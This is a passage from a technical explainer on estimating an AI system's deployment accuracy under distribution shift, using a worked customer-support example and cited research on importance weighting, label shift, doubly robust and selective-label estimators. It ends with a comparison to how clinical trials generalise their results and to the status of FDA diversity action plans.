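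Now suppose the shop introduces a new refund policy. Customers send the same disputes as before, but the assistant's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 60%. None of the input comparisons would change. The domain classifier that uses only the kind of question would still score 65%, and the embeddings would look the same.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) includes an extreme version of this problem, a synthetic dataset that keeps the original inputs but pairs each with the answer from another row chosen at random. The inputs and the frequency of each answer match the original data, so checking each separately would reveal no difference, although the relation between inputs and answers is gone. The paper's method uses two classifiers to distinguish this kind of change from a change in inputs. In effect, it measures how much the answers help to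 tell the datasets apart once the inputs are known, so it needs answers from both datasets.

Without labels for the deployment inputs, a team has to assume that something has stayed the same between the test and deployment. Amoukou and colleagues note that estimating performance from unlabelled inputs is ill-posed if there is no limit on how deployment can differ from the test.

### Splitting a fall in performance

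After the policy change, the assistant's true accuracy is 0.50 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.20 × 60% = 77.5%. That is 13.5 points below its test score of 91%. To see how much of the fall comes from the mix of questions and how much from the policy, write R_P(x) for the average loss on input x when the right answers follow the test's rules, and R_Q(x) for the average loss when they follow the rules in deployment. Singh and colleagues give the split as:

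Err(Q) − Err(P) = { E_Q[R_P(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)] } + E_Q[ R_Q(x) − R_P(x) ]

The part in braces is the effect of changing the mix while keeping the old relation between inputs and answers. For the shop, this is 16.5 − 9 = 7.5 points. The rest is the effect of changing the relation while keeping the deployment mix, which is 0.30 × 20 = 6 points.

The split depends on which mix the team uses to compare the old and new policies. In the test, billing disputes were only 15% of questions, so on that mix the policy would account for 3 points and the changed mix for the other 10.5. Cai and colleagues use a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both sets:

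s_shared(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ]

For the shop, this mix is about 69% account questions, 22% billing disputes and 9% questions in other languages.

| Mix used to compare the policies | Due to changed mix | Due to changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 7.5 points | 6 points |
| Shared | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Test | 10.5 points | 3 points |

All three splits are arithmetically correct. The deployment mix is the natural choice for the shop because it shows the error in a reweighted test score, which would be 83.5% when the true score is 77.5%. The shared mix is useful when overlap is poor. If the test had no Portuguese questions, for example, the team couldn't compute the deployment-mix split. Cai and colleagues compare the two relations only on inputs that both sets contain, then report how much the score drops between the test mix and the shared mix, and between the shared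 mix and the deployment mix. For the shop, those drops are about 2.5 and 6.5 points. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* instead proposes a definition of concept shift that still works without full overlap, and a way to estimate it from samples.

Every version needs R_Q, and computing it requires deployment inputs with their correct answers. Until the shop grades some billing disputes from after the policy change, its best estimate stays at 83.5%. Reviewers have to grade these disputes by the new policy, not the old answer key. Suppose they grade 200 and find 120 correct. Accuracy on billing disputes has then fallen from 80% in the test (120 of 150) to 60%, a drop of 20 points with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The policy change would account for 6 points of the overall fall, give or take about 3.

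Even then, the fall might not be due to the policy, because the new disputes could be harder than the old ones. That change in the mix wouldn't show, since both sets are labeled "billing dispute". The shop can check by updating the answers to the 150 old disputes and running the system on them again. If accuracy on those also falls to about 60%, the policy is the likely cause.

Cai and colleagues created a similar ambiguity on purpose. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. When they added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relation was largely due to the difference in education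 levels between the two states.

### Which kind of shift dominates in real data

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to census and traffic data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, included 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Most of those falls came mainly from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The paper's introduction puts the share at 80% and a later section at 87.2%. Individual cases varied widely:

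| Data | Change | Fall in accuracy | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason, as they were in the Maryland example. A census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income, and those factors differ between places. They expect the problem to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to give the right answer. That may hold for deciding whether a review is positive, but it fits a support assistant poorly, because a customer's message doesn't contain the refund policy.

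Later work partly supports that finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the expanded 2025 revision of the same study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes are the most prevalent, but it is not an independent replication. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) found one case of each kind. A model for predicting hospital readmissions performed worse on heart-failure patients than on general patients, mainly because the patients were different. An insurance model's accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation had changed, with annual income contributing most.

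The size of the visible shift in inputs may give some idea of the size of the hidden shift in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this on 680 social-science replication studies at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and similar characteristics did not fully explain why results differed between sites. But on a standardised scale, the relation between these characteristics and the outcomes often shifted less than the characteristics themselves. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones.

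The sites in that study were trying to run the same experiments, so their differences came from many small accidents. Jin and colleagues warn against applying the pattern where someone has deliberately changed the recruitment, and a new refund policy is also a deliberate change. Fries and colleagues did not find the pattern in their ecosystem data. The inputs differed least in later years at the same sites, more at randomly chosen new sites, and most at the hottest sites. But the relation between the inputs and evaporation from land and plants changed markedly over time and at the hottest sites, and less at randomly chosen new sites. A team that looked only at inputs would have judged it safest to use the model in later years at the same sites.

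### Separating population change from data faults

Inputs can also appear to shift because a system has started to record them differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can drop because people are listening less, and then more of them will leave. But it can also drop because a database fault has replaced some people's counts with zeros, which doesn't make them any more likely to leave.

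The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) without using the new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Another method, optimal transport, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes have stayed the same. The table gives each method's average error.

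| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, adjusting was worse than doing nothing.

An alternative, *counterfactual model testing*, reproduces each change separately on old data with known outcomes. Engineers use system records, such as whether a database lookup succeeded, to recreate the fault in the old inputs. They then reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, and run the model. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they repeat the run with that fault repaired. Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing-data faults, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.5 for importance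 weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

The shop could face this problem before launch if its live product cuts off messages after 500 characters and its test doesn't. A comparison would show that deployment messages are shorter. The team should then cut the test messages at 500 characters and rerun them, or remove the limit from the live product, rather than give short test questions more weight.

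The evidence so far comes from tabular data with simulated faults, and the main experiments assume that engineers have already identified each fault. In a 12-week illustration with the music service's model, Leest and colleagues found that a lookup failure affecting many records in week 6 did little harm. Their method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The outcomes that would have revealed the fall took 37 days to arrive.

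## Reweighting test results to the deployment mix

The 83.5% forecast was calculated by giving some of the shop's test results more weight than others. Weighting lets a team correct for the wrong mix of questions in a test without grading anything new. But the result depends on assumptions that the team can't fully check, and it is less precise than the original score.

### The identity and its assumptions

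Write p(x) and q(x) for how common an input is in the test and in deployment, and L for the loss on it. The expected loss in deployment is the average loss on each input, weighted by how often customers send that input:

Err(Q) = Σ q(x) E_Q[ L | x ]

= Σ q(x) E_P[ L | x ]

= Σ p(x) [ q(x) / p(x) ] E_P[ L | x ]

= E_P[ w(x) L ], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The step to the second line uses covariate shift. It replaces the average loss on each input in deployment with the average loss on the same input in the test, which assumes that neither the right answers nor the system has changed. The step to the third line divides by p(x), so it requires overlap, meaning that p(x) isn't zero for any input that customers send.

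The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used it to train models. Weighting the training examples makes a model that is too simple to fit well everywhere fit best where people will use it. Evaluators apply the same weights to test results:

| Kind of question | Weight | Test questions | Correct | Weighted correct |
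|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 | 800 | 760 | 475 |
| Billing disputes | 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| Other languages | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **910** | **835** |

The weights of the 1,000 questions add up to 1,000, so the estimate is 835 / 1,000 = 83.5%. Estimated weights rarely add up so neatly, and the usual remedy is to divide by their sum:

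weighted accuracy = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

Here c_i is 1 if the answer to question i was correct and 0 if it wasn't. When weights depend only on the kind of question, the assistant needs the same average accuracy within each kind, but not the same accuracy on every individual input.

The new refund policy breaks the covariate-shift assumption, so the weighted estimate stayed at 83.5% after true accuracy fell to 77.5%. A larger test under the old policy would make the shop more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

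### The cost in precision

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few results. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

= 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 150 × 2² + 50 × 4²) ≈ 584

The shop graded 1,000 questions, but the effective sample size after reweighting is about 584. A random sample of 584 questions would give a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 points. The stratified variance formula, with the deployment shares as W_k, gives 3.4 points, so the interval runs from about 80.1% to 86.9%. This margin is wider because the assistant's results vary most on the questions with the largest weights.

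The 50 questions in other languages account for 63% of the variance. If the shop graded 150 more such questions, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points, whereas 150 more account questions would leave it at 3.4. The 3.4-point margin assumes that the deployment mix is known. If the shop estimated the 50/30/20 split from 600 sampled conversations, the margin would rise to about 3.6 points.

### Weights from known shares

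The shop calculates its weights from counts. It sorts the test questions into kinds, then divides each kind's share of deployment questions by its share of test questions. This method is transparent and needs no statistical model, but it fails if the shares are out of date or if questions of the same kind differ in ways that affect accuracy.

Designers of some language model evaluations choose the weights themselves. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines accuracy on four public benchmarks, with weights of 0.40 for grade-school maths, 0.30 for easier competition maths, 0.20 for science questions and 0.10 for questions that invite common misconceptions. It describes the combined score as illustrative and recalculates it with equal weights and with weights that favour particular tasks, because the weights affect which combination of model and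 prompting strategy scores best. Such a score can reflect a company's priorities, but it predicts deployment accuracy only if the weights match real use and each benchmark resembles the corresponding questions in deployment.

### Weights from a classifier's odds

Counting becomes impractical when inputs differ in many ways, because most combinations of topic, language, length and device appear only a few times. One option is to model how common each input is in the test and in deployment, then divide the deployment frequency by the test frequency. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call this the naive approach and estimate the ratio directly. Modelling either distribution is hard with many features, and dividing by a small, badly estimated number makes the error worse.

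A domain classifier gives the ratio directly. If s(x) is its estimated probability that an input came from deployment, then:

w(x) = [ s(x) / (1 − s(x)) ] × (number of test inputs / number of deployment inputs)

With equally sized test and deployment samples, the classifier gives a question in another language a 0.8 probability of coming from deployment. Its weight is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the same as the weight calculated from the counts. This method needs a sample of deployment inputs, but they don't have to be graded. It also needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1, where small errors change the weight most. If the classifier gives an input 0.95 instead of the correct 0.90, the input's weight rises from 9 to 19.

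*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such weights recover a known accuracy. The researchers used 1,620 labelled recordings from 15 kinds of place and a fixed model that predicted the kind of place. They treated only some of the recordings as labelled, from 50 to 1,550, and compared the weighted accuracy on those with the accuracy on all 1,620. They calculated the weights from the model's own embeddings and repeated each setting 500 times.

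How well the weights worked depended on how the researchers chose the labelled recordings. When they picked recordings as different from each other as possible, unweighted accuracy was too low, and weighting by the classifier's odds brought it close to the true value with 300 labels or fewer. When they picked one typical recording from each cluster, the odds overcorrected, and two methods based on distances and local density did better. When they picked the recordings on which the model was least confident, no method corrected the bias. This was probably an overlap failure, since a set of only uncertain cases has no confident ones to weight more heavily.

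A team that chooses which conversations to grade can avoid much of this by selecting them with known probabilities. If it grades one in ten account questions, chosen at random, and every billing dispute, the correct weights are 10 and 1, and the team doesn't have to estimate them.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, reweighted scores on existing coding benchmarks to predict how four CodeLlama language models, now old, would score on other benchmarks. They estimated the weights from embeddings of the prompts alone. Across nine benchmarks, the average error was 1.1% for code correctness and 2.15% for the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

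These errors are small, but the targets were other benchmarks, not real users' requests. Shi and colleagues argue that the mix of prompts determines expected performance once the model and the evaluation criteria are fixed. But two benchmarks can contain similar problems and use tests of different strictness to check the answers. A model would then score differently on them, and no weighting of prompts would predict the gap.

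### Weights that match known totals

Sometimes a team knows the share of each group but not how the groups overlap. The shop might know that 20% of its customers write in other languages and 70% use the app, but not how many do both. *Calibration weighting* chooses weights that make the test match these shares. A common version, *raking*, scales the weights to match the language shares, then the app shares, and repeats until both match.

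Many sets of weights can match the same totals. Amoukou and colleagues choose the set closest to equal weights, which has the form:

w_i ∝ exp( ξ_1 φ_1(x_i) + … + ξ_k φ_k(x_i) )

Each φ is a characteristic to match, such as whether a question came from the app. The method adjusts the numbers ξ until the weighted test totals for these characteristics match the deployment totals. Keeping the weights close to equal limits the loss of precision.

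They compared this method with a domain classifier's odds on tabular data, using the ten-bin matching of features and predictions described earlier. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method's estimate and the model's true error in deployment. Each range covers four groups of shifts, sorted by how much the true error changed.

| What the researchers changed | Matched totals | Classifier's odds |
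|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0.7–1.4 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Inputs and how often each outcome occurs | 3.1–6.4 | 9.8–24.9 |

In the second row, the positive outcome made up 20% of the original data and 50% of the deployment data. Weights based only on inputs aren't designed for a change in how often an outcome occurs. Matching the model's predictions probably helps because predictions tend to follow outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues developed the best-performing method themselves and tested it on decision-tree models, not on text.

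Calibration can still miss differences in combinations of characteristics, just as comparing one characteristic at a time can. If the test has no Portuguese questions, no weights can raise their share to 1%, so exact matching has no solution. That failure alerts the team to the gap, whereas a domain classifier will weight the existing questions with no warning.

### Target-weighted cross-validation

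Calibration weighting has also corrected evaluations of environmental maps, where monitoring stations are rarely spread evenly over the mapped area. The usual evaluation is *cross-validation*, which repeatedly holds out some stations, trains the model on the others, and measures its error on the held-out ones. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) uses raking to weight these errors so that the held-out cases match the places on the map in environmental characteristics and distance to the nearest training station. Distance is included because predictions tend to get worse further from a measurement.

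The main simulation used datasets of 200 observations, with 100 repetitions of each setting. The observations were spread at random, in clusters, or mostly at one end of an environmental gradient. With clustered or skewed observations, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error because a held-out point usually had a training point nearby. Holding out whole blocks of the map tended to overestimate it. Only calibration weights and classifier-based importance weights, both used with buffered validation, gave nearly unbiased estimates for all three patterns and both prediction models. Buffered validation removes the training points within a varying distance of each held-out point, so that the test includes places far from training data.

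Brenning and Suesse then applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany, based on 503 stations. Half the stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more than in the countryside. Weighted estimates of the error were typically 15–35% lower than unweighted ones, because most of the map is rural and easier to predict. Nobody knows the true error between stations, so the case study can't confirm the lower figures. The simulations are better evidence that the method works. The effective sample size was only 63, so a small number of stations determined most of the result.

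### Which characteristics to include

The weights should include characteristics that differ between the test and deployment and are linked to the loss, because leaving one out biases the estimate. If the shop matched only the share of billing disputes and ignored language, its estimate would be 0.70 × 92.9% + 0.30 × 80% = 89.1%, or 5.6 points too high. The effective sample size would be 850, so this estimate would look more precise than one that also matched language.

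Weighting on irrelevant characteristics makes the estimate less precise. App questions make up 30% of the test but 70% of deployment, so they get a weight of 2.33 and website questions get 0.43. Suppose app use is unrelated to both accuracy and the kind of question. Multiplying these weights by the existing ones would leave the expected estimate at 83.5%, but it would cut the effective sample size from 584 to about 331 and widen the margin of error from 3.4 points to 4.5.

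Brenning and Suesse found a similar loss of effective sample size in their simulations. When they matched one environmental characteristic and distance, the effective sample size was 58% of the actual size for clustered observations and 40% for skewed ones. When they matched four characteristics in finer categories, two of them irrelevant, it fell to 13% and 19%, respectively. The extra detail made little difference to the average error of the estimates, and matching relatively few characteristics removed most of the bias.

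Subject knowledge is therefore a better guide to choosing characteristics than a domain classifier's accuracy, because irrelevant differences can raise that accuracy. The most useful characteristics for the shop are probably topic, language and whether the assistant has to look something up, since each could plausibly affect the error rate.

### Extreme weights and clipping

Suppose 5% of customers ask about gift cards but the test has only one such question. That question has a weight of 50, so whether the assistant gets it right changes the overall estimate by 5 points. According to Amoukou and colleagues, Shimodaira recognised in 2000 that exact weights avoid bias in large samples but can have such high variance that slightly biased weights do better.

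*Clipping* limits the weights to a maximum. If the shop clips at 2, the weight on questions in other languages falls from 4 to 2, while the other weights stay the same. The estimate becomes (475 + 240 + 60) / 900 = 86.1%, with a margin of 2.7 points. Clipping makes the estimate look more precise but moves it 2.6 points in the wrong direction. The estimate rises because clipping partly restores the test's mix, which gives less weight to the questions in other languages, and those are the hardest.

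For the shop, clipping at 2 adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. Clipping makes more sense for the gift-card question, where the unclipped estimate depends on a single result, but grading 50 more gift-card questions would be better than clipping or leaving the weights alone. A team that has to clip should report the estimate at several limits, along with how much of the total weight comes from the few largest weights. If the estimate changes a lot with the limit, the test has too few of the questions that matter most.

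### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, a team can estimate how often each outcome now occurs from the system's own decisions. Amoukou and colleagues credit the label-shift assumption to papers by Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Lipton and colleagues (2018). The correction uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the system makes each decision for each true outcome. For the 150 billing disputes in the test, it is:

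| | Assistant approves | Assistant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund owed (30 disputes) | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
| No refund owed (120 disputes) | 12 (10%) | 108 (90%) |

The assistant approved 24 of the 150 claims, or 16%. After the payment fault, it approves 28% of claims, but the shop doesn't yet know which ones were valid. Let v be the share of valid claims. Under label shift, the assistant still approves 40% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones, so:

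0.28 = 0.40v + 0.10(1 − v)

v = (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.60

Valid claims have risen from 20% to 60% of disputes, so each valid claim in the test gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 and each invalid one gets 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. These weights lower the estimated accuracy on disputes from 80% to the 60% calculated earlier. With more than two outcomes, the team solves one equation for each decision instead.

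This calculation works only if the assistant approves valid and invalid claims at different rates. If the rates were equal, the divisor, here 0.40 − 0.10, would be zero, and v could not be estimated from the approvals. Even with these different rates, the estimate is very imprecise because the 40% comes from only 30 valid claims. The 95% margin of error around v = 60% is about 36 percentage points. With 3,000 test disputes in the same proportions, it would fall to about 8 points.

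The calculation also can't show why approvals rose. A new system prompt might make the assistant more generous to everyone, and the formula would still count the whole rise as an increase in valid claims. Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the input, as when a disease that causes symptoms becomes more common. The method is of little use for open-ended replies, which have no short list of outcomes to count.

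### Combining weights with a model of the loss

Weighting isn't the only way to use the graded test. The shop could instead train a model on the test results to predict the loss on any question, then average its predictions over the questions that customers send. This works if the *loss model* is right, even if nobody knows the weights. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. If m(x) is the predicted loss, then:

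estimate = average of m(x) over deployment inputs + average of w(x) [ L − m(x) ] over test inputs

The second term uses the graded results to correct the loss model's errors. If the model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of question, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted average of m(x) over the test equals its average over deployment, so the two averages cancel and leave the ordinary weighted loss.

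The shop example illustrates both cases. The correct loss model predicts error rates of 5%, 20% and 40% for the three kinds of question, and the wrong one predicts 9% for all three. The correct weights are 0.625, 2 and 4, and the wrong weights are all 1.

| Loss model | Weights | First term | Correction | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 16.5% | 0 | 16.5% |
| Correct | Wrong | 16.5% | 0 | 16.5% |
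| Wrong | Correct | 9% | +7.5 points | 16.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% | 0 | 9% |

In practice, the loss model and the weights are usually both somewhat wrong. The remaining bias then depends on the product of their errors, so two small errors leave a much smaller bias. But the model and the weights often use the same characteristics, so omitting one can make both inaccurate. The estimator also requires the same assumptions as ordinary weighting. After the refund policy changes, the first three rows would still give 16.5%, although the true error rate is 22.5%.

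In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a related correction to make weighted scores for language models more precise. They assume that humans have graded a random part of the test, and that an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's outputs, has scored all of it. If the judge's scores happen to be unusually high on the human-graded part, the method lowers the human-graded average by an amount that depends on how closely the judge's scores track the human grades. A judge that scores everything too generously doesn't distort the result, because the method uses only the difference between the judge's average on the graded part and its average on the whole test.

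Their theory covers scores weighted to a deployment mix, but their experiments test only breakdowns of accuracy, such as by difficulty. Using the cheap signals made those breakdowns 2.7 to 11 times as statistically efficient. It is not yet known whether the gain is as large when a few questions carry most of the weight.

### When outcomes are known only for selected cases

So far, the shop has known the result for every test question, but many organisations learn outcomes only for cases that someone selected. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approved their loans, and a hospital has a blood result only if a doctor ordered the test. This problem is called *selective labels*, and it can occur alongside a change in the mix of cases.

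Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, half of them over 70. Doctors order a blood test for 80% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, so the hospital knows the result for 400 younger and 100 older patients. A model predicts the test result, and its predictions are wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Hospital B, where 70% of patients are over 70, wants to know what error rate to expect from the model.

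| Correction | Estimated error at hospital B |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| For the different mix of ages only | 17.4% |
| For the selection of patients only | 20% |
| For both | 24% |

The right answer is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 30% = 24%, and correcting for only one of the two problems falls short of it. Ulichney and Coston, in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove a formula that corrects for both. Let D be 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the chance that a patient like x at hospital A has a known outcome. Then:

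Err(Q) = E_P[ ( q(x) / p(x) ) × ( D / π(x) ) × L ]

The first ratio corrects for the mix of patients, and the second gives more weight to the kinds of patients doctors seldom test. In the example, a younger tested patient gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and an older one gets 1.4 / 0.2 = 7. Comparing hospital B's patients directly with hospital A's tested patients, rather than with all of A's patients, would give the same weights up to a constant factor. With these weights, the 500 known outcomes have an effective sample size of about 195.

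The formula requires four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome.
- The relation between those characteristics and the outcome is the same at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at hospital A had some chance of a test.
- The ratio q(x) / p(x) has an upper limit, so hospital A has at least some patients of every kind that hospital B treats.

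Hospital data can't show whether the first two hold, and allow only a partial check of the third. The first fails if doctors order tests because a patient looks ill in a way the records don't capture.

Ulichney and Coston turn the formula into a doubly robust estimator and test it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. Their original hospital, hospital 208, had a typical mix of patients, and they chose three others whose mixes differed. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 had more white patients, and hospital 283 had older patients and more whose ethnicity was "other" or unknown.

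For the main experiment, they kept 26 real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answer. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome but less likely to have their outcome recorded, and kept the share of recorded outcomes at about 30%. They trained the prediction model on 1,095 patients from hospital 208 and used another 730 from there for evaluation. The target samples were 1,829 patients from hospital 443, 2,120 from hospital 199 and 1,049 from hospital 283. They varied how strongly age affected whether an outcome was recorded, using eight levels with 20 runs at each.

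The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for the mix of patients overstated the error, increasingly so as selection became stronger. One that corrected only for selection worked at hospital 208 itself but not at the others. Using both sets of weights without a loss model also left substantial bias.

The combined estimator's advantage was smaller for overall accuracy, which depends on variance as well as bias. Correcting only for the mix of patients did about as well at hospital 443, as did correcting only for selection at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator was most accurate.

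Ulichney and Coston then used real results for four conditions: high levels of three blood markers (BNP, troponin-I and creatine kinase) and low blood oxygen. Doctors had tested only some patients, so the true error rates are unknown and the comparison can't establish which estimate is right. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199, the uncorrected estimate and the selection-only estimate were both much lower than the combined estimate. In other cases, such as troponin-I at hospital 199, the combined estimate roughly agreed with the estimates that corrected for only one problem. The choice of method can therefore change what a hospital expects from a model.

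A separate set of fully simulated tests broke the four assumptions one at a time. The combined estimator stayed unbiased when some kinds of patient had no known outcomes, and it was the least biased estimator when more of the new patients were of kinds that were rare at the original site. But every estimator became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both whether a patient's outcome was known and what it was, or when the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes changed.

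## How clinical trials deal with unrepresentative samples, and what carries over

A clinical trial measures how a treatment works in the people who enrolled, but doctors then prescribe it mostly to people who didn't. Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. They can make the sample more representative before a trial or correct the result afterwards, and many of their methods also work for AI tests. But medical researchers usually generalize a difference between two treatments, whereas AI evaluators usually generalize a system's score, which requires more assumptions.

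### How participants come to differ from patients

Eligibility rules for trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other drugs, partly to protect them and partly to make the treatment's effect easier to detect. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, the criteria of some HIV trials would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has tried to loosen such rules for cancer trials. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported in July on three new guidance documents about how well patients must function day to day, how long they must wait after an earlier treatment, and which laboratory results rule them out.

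The choice of sites matters too, because people who live near a research hospital are easier to recruit. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* gives this and convenience sampling as reasons participants may not represent patients. Several past trials by the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a US research network, had smaller shares of African American and Hispanic women and of patients over 40 than the overall population living with HIV.

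Eligible patients near a site still have to consent. Those who agree may trust doctors more than those who decline, or find it easier to take time off work, and either difference could affect how well they follow the treatment. The support assistant's test has equivalents of all three filters: rules about which conversations to include, the choice of which channels to sample, and customers' refusals to let the shop use their data.

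### Designing a trial around its patients

ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to an international guideline on trial statistics, calls for researchers to define an *estimand*, an exact description of the effect they want to estimate. The estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages), and how the analysis handles *intercurrent events*. These are events after treatment starts that affect what the outcome means, such as a patient switching to another drug. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) puts this step before any choice of data or algorithm, because many later problems come from confusing the scientific question with the one the available data can answer.

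The shop's target statement covers most of this but has no rule for intercurrent events. Suppose 10% of customers ask for a human before the assistant has finished, and the assistant is right in 83.5% of the other conversations. The shop would report 83.5% if it left out the interrupted conversations and about 75% if it counted them as failures. Either rule can be reasonable, but the shop should choose one before it sees the results.

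Researchers can also design the trial to resemble ordinary care. An *explanatory* trial asks whether a treatment can work under favourable conditions, and a *pragmatic* trial asks whether it does work in usual practice. The PRECIS-2 scale rates a design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) in each of nine areas:

- eligibility
- recruitment
- setting
- organisation of care
- flexibility in how staff deliver the treatment
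- flexibility in how closely patients must follow it
- follow-up
- main outcome
- main analysis

The scale rates each area separately instead of giving a total, because a trial can have broad eligibility but demand far more clinic visits than a normal patient would make. It was designed for trials, but its areas apply fairly well to AI tests. A test of a customer-support model would rate low on recruitment if staff wrote the questions, and low on organisation if the model ran without the live product's order lookup. It could still rate high on its main outcome if reviewers judged what a customer would care about.

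Enrolment goals address the mix of participants directly. The usual measure is the *participation-to-prevalence ratio*, a group's share of trial participants divided by its share of people with the disease. A ratio of 1 means proportional enrolment, and researchers often treat 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* gives figures for one arm of an Alzheimer's drug trial and for 2,048 Florida patients whom the trial's results might concern. Using those patients as the reference population gives these ratios:

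| Group | Share of trial arm | Share of Florida patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.4% | 64.5% | 0.97 |
| White | 73.5% | 40.5% | 1.81 |
| Hispanic | 5.5% | 21.5% | 0.26 |
| Asian or Pacific | 18.5% | 1.1% | about 17 |

The eligibility rules don't explain the low Hispanic figure. Only 782 of the 2,048 Florida patients met them, but 24.6% of those were Hispanic, slightly more than in the whole group. The gap must come from where the trial recruited and who agreed to join. The ratio of 17 suggests that location explains a lot of it, because the trial evidently drew on places with very different populations from Florida's. A low ratio therefore shows only that the trial has little evidence about a group relative to the chosen population, not that recruiters neglected that group.

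For an AI test, this ratio is the inverse of the importance weight. Questions in other languages made up 5% of the shop's test and 20% of its traffic, so their ratio is 0.25 and their weight is 4.

### The legal status of diversity action plans

The US Congress tried to make enrolment goals compulsory. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 requires sponsors of late-stage drug trials and certain device studies to submit a *diversity action plan*. The plan must include enrolment goals, the reasons for them and how the sponsor will meet them, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024).

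The duty is not yet in force. It applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, and the agency has published only a draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024). The FDA removed the draft from its website in January 2025, after executive orders against diversity programmes, and restored it under a court order. The page is still labelled "Not for implementation". The final version was due by 26 June 2025, according to AJMC's *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials*. Decentrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), an article by a company that recruits trial participants, reported that there was still no final version on 27 August 2026, so the FDA could not penalise a sponsor for having no plan. Congress has not repealed the law, so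 publishing final guidance would start the 180-day period.

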